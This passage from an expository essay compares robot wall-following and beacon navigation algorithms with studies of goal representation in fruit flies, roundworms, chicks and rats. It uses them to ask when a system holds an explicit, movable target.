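1. Drive along the line until you reach the target or hit an obstacle.
2. Turn left and follow the edge until you meet the line again, at a point closer to the target than where you hit the obstacle and with open ground ahead. Return to step 1.
3. If you come back to the hit point without finding such a place, stop, because the target can't be reached.

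The robot has to remember how far the hit point was from the target. LaValle (2020) notes in *The Bug2 strategy* that without comparing distances, the robot could cycle endlessly.

Bug2 reaches the target whenever the target can be reached. At the hit point, the line passes from open ground into the obstacle. Since the target is on open ground, the line must come out of the obstacle somewhere closer to the target. That place is on the edge the robot is following, so the robot will get there unless it finds another suitable place to leave first. Each hit is therefore closer to the target than the one before. The line crosses the obstacles only a finite number of times, so the robot can hit them only a finite number of times before it reaches the target.

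### How far the robot may have to travel

Let *D* be the straight distance from start to target and *p*ᵢ the perimeter of obstacle *i*. Bug1 goes once round each obstacle it meets and then at most half way round again to reach the closest point, so its path is never longer than

*D* + 1.5 Σ*p*ᵢ

For Bug2, let *n*ᵢ be the number of times the line from start to target crosses the edge of obstacle *i*. It goes into the obstacle and out again, so for a simple shape *n*ᵢ is 2. Each pair of crossings can send the robot round the obstacle at most once, which gives a limit of

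*D* + ½ Σ*n*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Suppose the target is 10 metres away and there are two obstacles, with perimeters of 8 and 12 metres. Bug1 travels at most 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 metres. If the straight line from the start to the target crosses each obstacle twice, Bug2 travels at most 10 + 8 + 12 = 30 metres. Bug2's limit rises to 50 metres with four crossings of each obstacle and 70 metres with six, while Bug1's stays at 40.

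Bug2 takes long paths only in special layouts. If each obstacle had its own rubber band stretched around it, and the start and the target were both outside every band, Bug2 would never pass the same point on an edge twice, however twisted the obstacles were. The limit in the example would then be 30 metres again.

No rule can guarantee much better than that without a complete map. Lumelsky and Stepanov prove this by starting the robot at the closed end of a long, narrow corridor that opens away from the target and letting it find its way by any rule. They then remove every piece of wall that it never touched. The robot would have behaved the same way without those pieces, so its path through what remains is the same. If it followed one wall out for a length *L* and then went straight to the target, it travelled *L* to get out and at least *L* + *D* to get back past its starting point and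 reach the target. The remaining wall has two faces of length *L*, so its perimeter is 2*L* and the path is at least *D* plus the perimeter. A robot that touches less of the wall leaves a smaller obstacle, and its path is still about *D* plus the perimeter or longer.

### Steering by a beacon

Bug1 and Bug2 both need the target's location. I-Bug, the "intensity bug" of Taylor and Lavalle's *Intensity-Based Navigation with Global Guarantees* (2014), instead uses a beacon at the target whose signal gets stronger as the robot gets closer. The robot can measure the signal's strength, turn to face the beacon, and detect walls by touch. It has no coordinates, compass or measure of how far it has driven.

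1. Face the beacon and drive until you reach it or hit a wall. If you have moved, store the signal strength at the wall.
2. Follow the wall until the signal reaches a peak, where it stops getting stronger.
3. If the peak is stronger than the stored value, return to step 1. If not, return to step 2.

The robot stores one other number, the strength at the start of each drive, which it uses to check whether it has moved.

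The proof resembles the one for Bug1. On every obstacle, the point nearest the beacon is a peak, and the obstacle doesn't block the way to the beacon from there, so the robot can always leave eventually. Each time the robot hits a new wall, the signal is stronger than it was at the previous hit, and each obstacle has a limited number of peaks. The path is never longer than *D* plus the sum, over all obstacles, of the perimeter times the number of peaks from which the way is open. With two such peaks on each obstacle, the limit in the example would be 50 metres.

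I-Bug fails when a closed wall surrounds the beacon. If the wall is rippled, a robot going round the outside meets one peak in signal strength after another. It can't tell a new peak from one it has already visited, so it never stops. Bug2 would stop when it got back to its hit point.

Taylor and Lavalle built the robot from Lego, with touch bumpers and an infrared sensor. They rejected Wi-Fi as a beacon because the signal reflects off walls, which can create false peaks, like the small well of attractant that misled the amoebae. They tested five layouts at least five times each and varied the start and end positions in some. The robot reached the beacon every time. At a U-shaped obstacle, the sharp corners made it stray from the wall, but it always found the wall again.

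According to McGuire and colleagues, the walls had to be lower than the robot so that the infrared light could reach it. The walls therefore blocked the robot but not the cue, as a good detour test requires. They also say that the sensor gave only a rough bearing and no distance, so the robot could not make the comparison in step 3, and that the layouts didn't require it. If so, the experiments show that a cheap robot can switch between driving and wall-following, but they didn't test the part of the rule that prevents endless loops.

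### Noise and drift

The proofs assume perfect sensors. McGuire and colleagues tested several of the rules in a simulator that generated 200 indoor layouts of 14 by 14 metres, with corridors, rooms and doorways. Each robot had 300 seconds to get within a metre of the target.

With perfect information about position, the wall-follower almost never reached the target, because the target was usually away from the walls. The common-sense rule reached it about 60 per cent of the time, and Com1 and Bug2 about 90 per cent. Bug2 probably missed some targets because it is proven to arrive eventually, but not necessarily within 300 seconds.

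Indoors, a robot often estimates its position by adding up its own movements, so small errors in its measured speed accumulate. McGuire and colleagues added random errors to the speed, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.2 metres per second. All the rules performed worse, and Bug2 was among the most affected. It may leave a wall only where it meets its line, so an error in position makes it look for the line in the wrong place. The common-sense rule declined least, though it still fell to about 40 per cent. Above 0.05 metres per second it did better than all the others, because it uses its position only to work out the direction of the target.

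As errors in the measured distance to the target grew, Com1's one stored number became useless and its success rate fell towards 60 per cent, the rate for the common-sense rule without that number.

McGuire and colleagues also tested a rule called Alg2, which works like Com1 but also stores every hit point and turns round when it meets one again. It coped better with bad distance readings because it still had the stored points. Large errors in position sometimes helped it by accident. In one run, the robot turned round at a place it had never visited because its faulty position estimate matched a stored hit point, and this let it escape and reach the target.

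A wall-following robot's guarantee of reaching its goal depends on its sensors as well as its rule. A robot that fails in a real building might have succeeded with the same rule and accurate sensor readings.

### Moving the exit, the beacon and the stored target

If an experimenter moves the exit of a maze from the east side to the north side and restarts a wall-following robot from the same place, the robot will find the new exit as long as the walls are all connected. It takes the same path as before until it reaches the place where the wall has changed, because it responds only to the wall. Someone who counted only arrivals might wrongly conclude that the robot was heading for the exit and had adjusted to the change. The robot also stores nothing that an experimenter could change to send it somewhere else.

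With the Pledge algorithm, an experimenter can change the heading, and the robot may then leave the maze by a different exit. But the heading is a direction to drive in and does not correspond to any particular exit. Changing the count has even less effect. If someone adds 360 degrees while the robot is at the pillar, the robot goes round the pillar once more, leaves from the same corner and drives north along the same line. Similarly, the bacterium with a few extra methyl groups soon goes back to climbing towards the same place.

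Bug2 is different. Suppose a cross on the floor marks the target, 10 metres east of the start. If you rub out the cross and paint it somewhere else, the robot still drives to the old place and stops on bare floor, because it can't sense the cross. If you leave the room alone and change the stored coordinates to a point 10 metres north, the robot follows a new line, meets different obstacles, gets round them and stops at the new point. Bug2 therefore passes a target shift. (If the robot is already under way, the experimenter must also draw a new line and clear the stored hit point, since these belong to the old target.)

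I-Bug follows its beacon, so it responds to a cue shift, but it can get stuck if the beacon moves while it is following a wall. Suppose the robot hits a wall where the signal strength is 0.5 and stores that value. If someone then moves the beacon so far away that the signal along that wall is at most 0.3, no peak will exceed the stored value, and the robot will circle the obstacle forever. Moving the beacon while the robot is crossing open ground avoids this, because the robot stores a new value at the next wall.

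The value I-Bug stores is a record of the past, not a target. The closest thing to a target in its program is the signal strength at which it stops, which is the maximum and occurs only at the beacon. Lowering that threshold could make the robot stop short of the beacon, but sending it to another corner of the room would require moving the beacon.

Drift suggests a way to test for stored coordinates without opening the robot. If someone lifts a Bug2 robot that tracks its position from its wheels and sets it down two metres farther east without turning them, it will stop two metres east of the target. An I-Bug robot moved the same way will still reach its beacon. But the test isn't conclusive, since a robot that replayed a list of movements in an empty room would also miss by two metres.

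For these robots, an explicit target is neither necessary nor sufficient for succeeding at detours. The robot following the common-sense rule has an explicit target, which an experimenter can move by changing two numbers, but a U-shaped wall traps it. I-Bug, which stores no location, gets around any arrangement of obstacles that leaves a way through, provided its signal is accurate. A detour test would rank I-Bug higher, but only the common-sense robot would pass a target-shift test.

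A robot's explicit target can differ from the place where an observer sees it finish. Lumelsky and Stepanov point out that their rules can find a maze exit whose location is unknown if the robot's target is a point infinitely far away. The robot then leaves through the exit while heading toward that point.

They also note that Bug1 doesn't need coordinates, only the target's direction and distance at each moment. An engineer could therefore build one robot that calculates these from stored coordinates and another that reads them from a beacon. Both would run the same three steps and, in the same room, take the same path. The engineer could redirect the first robot by changing its stored coordinates, but would have to move the beacon to redirect the second. Only the first robot stores an explicit target, though the three steps are equally fixed in both.

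## Flies and worms that steer by a stored target

An engineer gave Bug2 its movable target, but it is harder to find out whether an animal has one, because nobody designed the animal. The best evidence comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Researchers have found cells in its brain that represent the direction it is trying to walk in, and have changed that direction by stimulating the cells.

### Holding a heading

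In these experiments, a researcher glues a fly in place on top of a small ball that floats on air. When the fly walks, the ball rolls under its feet, and a computer moves a bright vertical bar around a curved screen to match the fly's turns. The bar stays the same size, so it resembles a distant landmark such as the sun. A warm, hungry fly often picks a direction relative to the bar and keeps walking that way. Different flies pick different directions. Biologists call this behaviour *menotaxis*.

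In 2019 Jonathan Green and colleagues tested whether the flies were walking straight only by chance. According to Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, flies kept the bar at the same angle for tens of minutes, and sometimes over an hour. When the researchers made the bar jump sideways, the flies slowed down and turned until it was back at the old angle, turning harder after bigger jumps.

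A bar jump is a cue shift, and a fly that follows the bar doesn't prove it has an explicit target. Two flies in front of the same bar can hold different headings, so something inside them must differ. The difference could be a stored heading, or a lopsided response to the bar that balances at a different angle in each fly.

Green and colleagues therefore moved a signal inside the brain without moving the bar. Cells called EPG neurons form a ring, and at any moment one part of the ring is more active than the rest. This bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. When the researchers stimulated the cells to move the bump, the flies slowed down and turned by an angle that matched the bump's shift.

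Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, repeated this test in four flies by a different method. They puffed a chemical onto neurons that normally signal turns to the EPG ring, which made the bump jump as if the fly had turned. In 40 per cent of trials the fly then turned and brought the bump back to where it had been. On average, the flies turned in the direction that returned the bump by the shorter route. So the flies respond to the direction of the error in their compass, even though nothing outside them has moved.

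### A second signal for the goal

While a fly walks steadily in its chosen direction, its heading and its goal are the same, so a cell that follows one will seem to follow the other. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two by making a bar jump 90 degrees, holding it there for two seconds whatever the fly did, and then letting the fly control it again. They analysed the trials in which the fly returned to its old heading, because its goal had presumably stayed the same.

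The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, as expected of a compass. The FC2 neurons, in a nearby structure called the fan-shaped body, also have a bump of activity, but on average it stayed where it was. The samples were small (14 trials from 5 flies for EPG, 17 trials from 7 flies for FC2), but the difference was clear.

Monarch butterflies seem to have similar cells. In *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023) recorded neurons in tethered butterflies that flew at a constant angle to an artificial sun. Some of the neurons changed their preferred direction when the researchers reset the butterfly's goal, but not when they disturbed its compass.

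### From two directions to one turn

A third group, the PFL3 neurons, receives both signals. A fly has 24 of them, and 12 send their output to each side of the brain. The fly turns toward the side with more activity.

Let *H* be the fly's heading and *G* its goal, both measured clockwise from the same fixed direction. Each PFL3 neuron adds two cosine-shaped inputs, one that depends on *H* and one that depends on *G*. The wiring shifts the heading signal in opposite directions for the right-hand and left-hand cells. The shift is 67.5 degrees each way in the model from *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024).

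If the cells simply added their inputs, the total for each side would be the same for every heading, because cosines spaced evenly round a circle cancel out. But a PFL3 neuron's firing rate rises more steeply as its input grows. Suppose, for simplicity, that it fires in proportion to the square of its input. The totals for the two sides, leaving out a constant factor, are then

*R* = 1 + cos(*H* − *G* + 67.5°)

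*L* = 1 + cos(*H* − *G* − 67.5°)

and the difference is

*R* − *L* = 1.85 sin(*G* − *H*)

If the fly faces 30 degrees to the left of its goal, *R* is 1.79 and *L* is 0.87, so it turns right. When it faces its goal, both are 1.38 and it walks straight. The steering rule is therefore

d*H*/d*t* = *k* sin(*G* − *H*)

where *k* sets how strongly the fly steers. If *k* is 100 degrees per second, a fly that is 10 degrees off course turns at 17 degrees per second, and one that is 90 degrees off turns at 100.

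Recordings from the two sides support this. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that PFL3 activity peaked when the fly faced about 70 degrees to one side of its goal or the other, and that a difference in activity between the two sides preceded turns by about a tenth of a second. When they stimulated the PFL3 neurons on one side for two seconds, flies generally turned to that side. Stimulating similar-looking cells with different connections had no such effect.

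The sine rule has a flaw because sin 180° is zero. A fly facing exactly away from its goal would get no signal to turn, and one 175 degrees off would turn at only 9 degrees per second. Engineers call this false nulling. Real flies don't get stuck this way. When Westeinde and colleagues rotated the virtual scene by 180 degrees, the flies turned at least as fast as they did after a 90-degree rotation.

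The researchers traced the extra speed to PFL2 neurons, which receive much the same inputs as PFL3 neurons but with the heading signal shifted by 180 degrees. They are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Stimulating them made flies turn faster, often in an unpredictable direction, and step backwards if they had been walking forwards. So PFL3 neurons determine which way the fly turns, and PFL2 neurons in effect raise *k* when the error is large. If *k* were always high, the fly would overshoot, as the integral controller in the heated room does when it adds up errors too fast.

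### Giving a fly a new heading

If the FC2 bump is the goal in this rule, moving it should send the fly in a new direction. Mussells Pires and colleagues gave FC2 neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to activate them at one of two places in the fan-shaped body. The two places were about half its width apart, which should correspond to roughly 180 degrees. The fly could still control the bar as usual.

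The 16 flies tended to hold one heading when the laser was at the first place and another when it was at the second, and the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average. In 10 control flies without the light-sensitive protein, the headings overlapped much more. Flies that started further from the new heading took longer to reach it, and flies that were standing still when the laser came on were slower or less likely to reach it.

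This is a target shift. The fly turned until it reached a particular heading and then kept to it. If the laser had merely pushed the fly to turn, as stimulating PFL3 neurons on one side does, the fly should have kept turning for as long as the laser was on.

Each fly has its own learned offset between the bar and its EPG bump, so the same laser position corresponded to different headings in different flies. The researchers therefore couldn't send every fly to the same angle from the bar.

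The laser changes the goal, *G*, much as turning a dial changes a thermostat's set point, but the rule that uses *G* appears to stay the same. In the model, the same wiring and formula work for every value of *G*, with an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees across the full range of goals. Cheng (2022), in *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, describes Powers's proposal that control systems are stacked in levels, with the higher ones adjusting the set points of the lower ones. The steering circuit would be one of the lower ones, and it need not contain anything about why the fly is going that way.

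The target is also only a direction, like the stored heading in the Pledge algorithm. If a gust of wind moved a fly ten centimetres sideways, the steering rule would make it continue parallel to its old path, because no error in heading would remain. None of these experiments put an obstacle in the fly's way. A fly that followed this rule alone would keep turning back towards the closed end of a U-shaped trap.

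### What sets the goal, and for how long

Normally there is no laser, so something else has to set the FC2 bump, and Mussells Pires and colleagues showed that recent experience can do it. They blew air at a fly from a fixed direction in its virtual world for 30 seconds, and the fly walked upwind. Then they turned the air off and made the bar jump by 180 degrees. Flies typically turned back to the direction that had been upwind, and some did so for all six directions the researchers tried.

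Flies whose EPG neurons could not pass on their signals still walked upwind while the air was blowing, but didn't return to that direction afterwards. While the wind blows, a fly can turn left whenever it feels the wind on its left. The same fly can apparently steer by a stored target half a minute later. *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* draws the same distinction more generally: an animal may need no explicit goal while its cues are continuously available, but it does need one to reach a remembered shelter.

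Disabling PFL3 neurons had a smaller effect. The researchers could disable only about 10 of the 24, and these flies found 0.55 to 1.33 fewer of the six directions than flies with working cells, about what the researchers' model predicted for a partial loss.

Smell can also set the goal. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) put flies in the dark with a constant wind and a virtual corridor of vinegar odour 50 millimetres wide. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, repeatedly stepping out into clean air and returning. While a fly was outside, its FC2 neurons signalled the direction back to the edge.

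In one version of the experiment, the odour corridor lay at 45 degrees to the wind. After a fly had followed it for ten minutes, the researchers removed the odour while the fly was outside the corridor. The flies kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to it, even hundreds of millimetres past where it had been. They could also follow a corridor that jumped 20 millimetres away each time they left it. Siliciano and colleagues conclude that flies store the direction of the edge but not its distance, which makes sense because odours drift.

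A stored direction can last much longer than this. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, kept flies on the ball and fed them drops of sugar. Of 81 flies, 26 survived for at least a week, and many of them travelled in roughly one direction for tens or hundreds of metres. For another 19 flies, the researchers turned the virtual scene by 90 degrees every hour, and most flies corrected for most of the turns.

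They also switched off the bar for twelve hours at night with 29 other flies. In the dark, the flies walked in circles and made no net progress. In the morning they set off in a direction that differed from the previous day's by an average of 29 degrees, compared with 24 degrees when the bar had stayed on all night. Random directions would differ by about 90 degrees on average.

An observer who watched only at night would have seen no sign of a target. Daytime behaviour can mislead too, since some flies spent whole days off their usual course and later returned to it. Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turned back vigorously after some jumps of the scene and not at all after others. One fly corrected the first of four jumps, spaced a minute apart, but not the other three. The researchers think the brain can turn the strength of steering up or down, which in the formula would mean changing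 *k* and leaving *G* alone, so a fly that doesn't correct a jump may still have a goal.

It is less clear where the fly stores the goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's longer-term direction seemed unchanged. They suggest that the lasting record may be stored in the strengths of the connections to these cells, and that the bump only passes it on. The week-long goals are harder to explain. The offset between the bar and the EPG bump sometimes changes within half an hour, so a goal stored relative to the EPG bump should be wrong by the next day. Weisman and colleagues suggest that the offset may become more stable after days of practice, that the goal may shift with it, or that the long-term behaviour may use a different mechanism.

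### Worms that return to the conditions where they ate

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, but feeding can change which temperature it seeks. *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans*, a review, describes the standard experiment. Researchers grow worms with food at a temperature between 15 and 25 °C, then put them on an agar plate that is warmer in some places than in others. The worms crawl to the temperature they grew up at and then move along a line of equal temperature. If they are then fed at a new temperature, their preference changes within two to four hours. Worms that have spent several hours at a temperature without food scatter or avoid that temperature.

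Two worms on the same plate can head for different places because of where they last ate. This is close to a target shift, but an effect of history isn't enough to show that the worms have an explicit target. *E. coli* from sparse and dense cultures also behave differently in the same temperature gradient, because they have different proportions of receptors.

The worm is usually described as having a target. According to *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis*, it stores a set point, adjusts it to the temperature at which it has been living, and compares the current temperature with it. The worm crawls towards the cold when the temperature is above the set point, and follows lines of equal temperature when it is near the set point. Below the set point, the study found no preference for warmer or colder areas.

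That last result complicates the case for a set point but doesn't rule one out, since an air conditioner also acts on only one side of its set point. But worms that turned back only from the warm side would spread out over much of the cold part of the plate, except for those that happened to reach the right temperature and followed it. Other accounts describe movement up the gradient as well. One of them, *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli*, reports that killing the two AFD neurons, the worm's main temperature sensors, disrupts movement in both directions and abolishes the line-following.

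Worms respond to salt in a similar way, seeking the concentration at which they have eaten and avoiding the one at which they have starved, according to *Salt chemotaxis and its plasticity in hermaphroditic nematodes*. To separate the effects of salt and food, the experiment in *DAF-16/FOXO promotes taste avoidance learning independently of axonal insulin-like signaling* uses four groups of worms. They spend six hours at a salt concentration of 25 or 100 millimolar, with or without food. The researchers then release them on a plate that is saltier on one side and let them move about for 45 minutes. A drop of poison at each end paralyses the worms that reach it, so that the researchers can count them.

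### A stored value or a changed response

Feeding may change a stored value, such as 20 °C, that the worm compares with the current temperature. Or it may change how the worm's sensors respond, so that the same simple rule brings the worm to rest somewhere else.

*Serotonin Control of Thermotaxis Memory Behavior in Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* takes the first view, treating AFD as both a temperature sensor and a memory device. *Genetic screens identified dual roles of microtubule-associated serine threonine kinase and CREB* says only that the worm's nervous system "apparently compares" past and present temperatures.

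Much of the evidence fits either view. Aoki, Shiota and colleagues (2022), in *cGMP dynamics that underlies thermosensation in temperature-sensing neuron regulates thermotaxis behavior*, describe how AFD's response to warming depends on the temperature at which the worm has been living. Suppose AFD responds only above some threshold, the worm turns more often while it responds, and a few hours with food at a warmer temperature raise the threshold from 17 to 25 degrees. The worm will then turn back at a warmer place. The threshold could be called a set point, but it is part of the sensor. Like the heater that weakens as it warms, the worm needs no separate comparison.

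The worm's salt neurons make the second view more concrete. The review *Chemosensory signal transduction in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes ASEL, which responds when the salt concentration rises and is active as the worm runs up the gradient, and ASER, which responds when the concentration falls and makes the worm turn sharply. With only these two responses, the worm would climb towards more salt, much as a bacterium climbs towards aspartate. *Plasticity in gustatory and nociceptive neurons controls decision making* reports that experience changes ASER's response. After 30 seconds in salty liquid, ASER did not respond when the researchers took the salt away. After longer exposures, up to ten minutes, ASER responded in more of the worms and more strongly.

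Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because worms that spend hours at the same salt concentration later seek it if they had food and avoid it if they had none. Some mechanism must combine salt concentration with the presence of food. It could be a memory of the concentration as good or bad, or a pair of sensor responses that food strengthens and hunger reverses.

Experiments that remove ASER's function don't show where the worm stores its preferred salt level. *Using a Robust and Sensitive GFP-Based cGMP Sensor for Real-Time Imaging* notes that worms need ASER to adjust this preference, and that mutants whose ASER doesn't respond to changes in salt show no preference for the level at which they grew up. But a worm that can't sense salt properly couldn't show such a preference even if its memory were intact. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent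 chemotaxis*, from 2025, says it is still unclear how nervous systems encode remembered intensities for many stimuli.

In the fly, researchers could tell the goal from the heading because different cells carry them, and a bar jump moved one signal without the other. Recording from the worm's AFD neuron can't separate the goal from the current reading in this way, because the remembered temperature already affects how the cell responds to the present one. A stronger test would be to look for another part of the worm whose stimulation sends a worm fed at 17 degrees to 25 without changing how AFD responds to warmth.

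## Chicks and rats whose actions change their effect or value

A fly that turns towards a stored heading reaches it because turning right always moves the scene to its left. An experimenter can reverse the effects of an animal's movements without changing its goal, or make the food it works for less desirable without changing what its movements do. Moving the target doesn't test how an animal responds to either change. A Bug2 robot given new coordinates drives to the new place without having learned what its wheels do, and it would do so whether or not anything useful was there.

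### A runway through the looking glass

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes a runway where chicks had to walk away from a food cup to reach it, as Alice does with things in Lewis Carroll's looking-glass world. A lamp shone through a long window on one side of a narrow alley, and photocells on the other side followed the chick's shadow. Whenever the chick moved, a motor pulled the food cup in the same direction.

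For 20 of the 40 chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If one of them stood 10 centimetres from the cup and walked 5 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 10 centimetres away and the gap grew to 15. If the chick instead backed away by 10 centimetres, the cup moved 20 and reached it. For the 20 control chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it for twice the usual distance. For half of each group, the cup moved alone, and for the other half it was part of a bottomless box that slid along with it, so everything the chick could see moved too.

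The chicks had hardly walked anywhere before, because they lived in small cages, in the dark except for five minutes every hour. On the fourth day, after a night without food, Hershberger put each chick beside the cup 20 times and let it eat, then did so five more times the next day. The cup stood still throughout, so the chicks learned that it held food but not how it would move.

Each chick then had ten trials a day for ten days. It started 7.6 centimetres from the cup and moved to a more distant starting point after four successes in a row. If it reached the cup within a minute, it could eat for five seconds.

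| Trials in which the chick reached the food | Cup moves half as far as the chick | Cup moves twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup moves | 99% | 35% |
| Everything in view moves | 94% | 22% |

The control chicks did well, so the moving cup alone did not cause the difficulty. Half of the chicks whose whole view moved twice as far never got past the nearest starting point, and they reached the food in about one trial in ten. The more active ones chased the cup to the end of the alley up to five times in one trial.

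Suppose a chick walks towards the cup at a speed *cg*, where *g* is the gap and *c* is a constant, and the cup moves *m* times as far as the chick. Then

d*g*/d*t* = (*m* − 1)*cg*

When the cup stands still, *m* is 0 and the gap closes. When *m* is 0.5, the gap closes half as fast, and when *m* is 2, it grows at an increasing rate. The chick follows the same rule in each case, but at *m* = 2 the feedback is positive instead of negative. Similarly, a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater would make a cold room colder.

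Hershberger took this as support for Powers's theory. In his view, a chick selects what it wants to see grow larger, and its legs move automatically to bring that about. It can't select the leg movements themselves, so it can't reverse them when they start to have the opposite effect.

A system that learned the effects of its actions could overcome this problem. It might store a single estimate of how much each step forward shrinks the gap, and correct it after every step. In the reversed runway the estimate would soon turn negative, and the system would start backing away. Hershberger points out that Powers's theory allows for this kind of reorganisation, so the chicks might eventually have learned to back away, though they hadn't after 100 trials.

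But the bacterium can pass the looking-glass test without learning. Its rule is to swim straight for longer while the sugar is getting stronger, whichever way it is heading. If the sugar gradient moved the same way as the cell and twice as far, swimming away from the source would bring it closer, so the concentration would rise and the cell would keep going. I-Bug, which turns to face its beacon and drives toward it, would never reach it. So a fixed rule can pass the test if it depends on whether the last move helped, but not if it depends on where the target is.

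Restoring the normal effect would distinguish the bacterium from a learner, because a learner would back away from the food at first, while the bacterium would immediately climb towards its source. On the last day, Hershberger switched off the motor and gave every chick ten ordinary trials. The chicks from the reversed runway immediately did better, reaching the food in at least 97 per cent of these trials, so they had not learned to walk the other way.

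### Chicks that found a way round

Some chicks in the reversed runway did reach the food regularly for a time. When only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the one place where the chick and the cup would meet. The chicks learned to walk to the tape, turn round and eat. Hershberger compares this to an ordinary detour problem, in which an animal first approaches the end of the barrier. Nine of the ten chicks managed four successes in a row from the farthest start. But as they improved, they began to turn towards the cup too early, and it sped away from them. All of them then got worse, and they ended up running in circles after the cup.

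Chick 3, whose whole view moved, did much better than the rest of its group, succeeding in 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its head up and sidestepped left until it was facing the glitter tape, which in its box hung directly above the cup. Then it lowered its head and ate. When it lowered its head too soon, it saw the cup and chased it away, as the others did. It had learned a sequence of movements that worked as long as it ignored the food, but its way of approaching food hadn't changed. Someone who counted only arrivals would have grouped this chick with the controls.

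### Spoiling the food

The other test, *outcome devaluation*, changes how much an animal wants the result of its action. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used it on rats:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also receive another kind of food that doesn't depend on what they do.
2. Half of the rats acquire an aversion to the food they worked for, and the other half to the free food. The usual method is to let a rat eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill.
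3. The rats can press the lever again, but pressing no longer brings any food. Psychologists call this an *extinction test*.
4. Pressing brings food again, so that the researchers can check whether the two aversions are equally strong.

In the extinction test, the rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. The two aversions were about equally strong. Since both groups disliked a food, a general effect of feeling ill can't explain the difference. In one of the two experiments, the foods also alternated strictly within each session, so the rats encountered both in the same place at the same times.

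The lever delivers no food in step 3 because, if it did, a rat that didn't know what pressing brings could press, get a pellet it now disliked, and learn from that to press less. Without food, the rat has never got a bad pellet by pressing, so to press less it must combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. Pressing without food fades in every rat, so the test compares rats with different aversions.

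Newer experiments often make the comparison within each rat. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes rats that worked for both food pellets and a sugar solution. On one day, a rat had one food for 15 minutes and then an injection of lithium chloride. On another day, it had the other food for 15 minutes and then an injection of harmless salt water. The researchers did this five times. The lithium chloride made the pellets unpleasant for half of the rats and the sugar solution unpleasant for the other half.

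### What a rule needs in order to pass

A simple rat might store one number, the value of pressing the lever. The number rises towards 1 while presses bring good pellets, and falls by a tenth after each press that brings nothing. Illness gives this rat a distaste for pellets, but the rat doesn't press the lever while it is learning this distaste, so the number stays at 1. In the extinction test, the number falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, whichever food made the rat ill, so the rat fails the test.

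Another rat stores two numbers, the chance that a press brings a pellet (say 1) and the value of a pellet (also 1), and multiplies them. Illness changes the value of a pellet to −1, so the value of pressing becomes −1 before the rat presses the lever again. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a 2011 paper, describes a computer model that also values the food at 1 before the poisoning and −1 after it. Researchers who build learning algorithms call the one-number method *model-free* and the two-number method *model-based*.

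Passing shows that an animal has stored a link between an action and a particular outcome, and has stored the outcome's value separately, so that the value can change without the animal taking the action. It doesn't show that the animal has gone beyond fixed rules, because multiplying two numbers is as fixed a rule as any in a thermostat. An animal can reach the lever from every corner of the box and get round a barrier in front of it without storing the link or the value. Bug2 does both and has an explicit target, but its program doesn't store what the target is worth, so it would keep driving to a charging point that no longer worked. The bacterium doesn't store such a value either, and climbs towards a chemical that it can't eat.

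Worms that avoid the salt concentration at which they starved come closer to doing what the rat does. But they were hungry while exposed to the salt, so a single changed response to salt can explain their behaviour. The same explanation doesn't work for the rat, because the lever plays no part in its illness. Still, the rat's behaviour doesn't show that it compares its present state with a stored end state, as a thermostat does.

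The test could also have settled whether Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan ran outside after the banana only from habit. A chimpanzee acting from habit would still have run outside, even if he had eaten bananas until he was tired of them before he saw Köhler throw one out of the window.

### Belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a standard for explaining an animal's action by its mental states. The standard, restated in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995), requires experiments to show that the action comes from the rational interaction of a belief about what the action causes and a desire for the outcome. Devaluing the outcome tests for the desire, and changing what the action causes, as the reversed runway does, tests for the belief.

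They wanted a strict standard because people readily see purposes in behaviour. Unless scientists can say when an explanation based on purpose is wrong, people could apply it even to plants, since sunflowers turn towards the light and mimosa leaves fold when touched.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that Hershberger's chicks might have had the right kind of belief. The chicks in the reversed runway still reached the food in about 30 per cent of trials, which might be often enough to sustain a belief that approaching food works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the case of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food. The pigeon pecked at the signal, and the experimenters then changed the arrangement so that any peck cancelled the food. The pigeon kept pecking at first but gradually stopped. With no pecks to cancel it, food followed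 the signal again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

If the bird had kept pecking because it believed that pecking brings food, food that arrived after a peck should have strengthened that belief. But food arrived only when the bird had not pecked, and that food made it start pecking again. This is good evidence about the pigeon, though it applies to chicks only by analogy. The performance of the chicks that learned to use the glitter tape rose and fell in a similar way, but Hershberger explains their decline by competing attractions to the tape and the cup.

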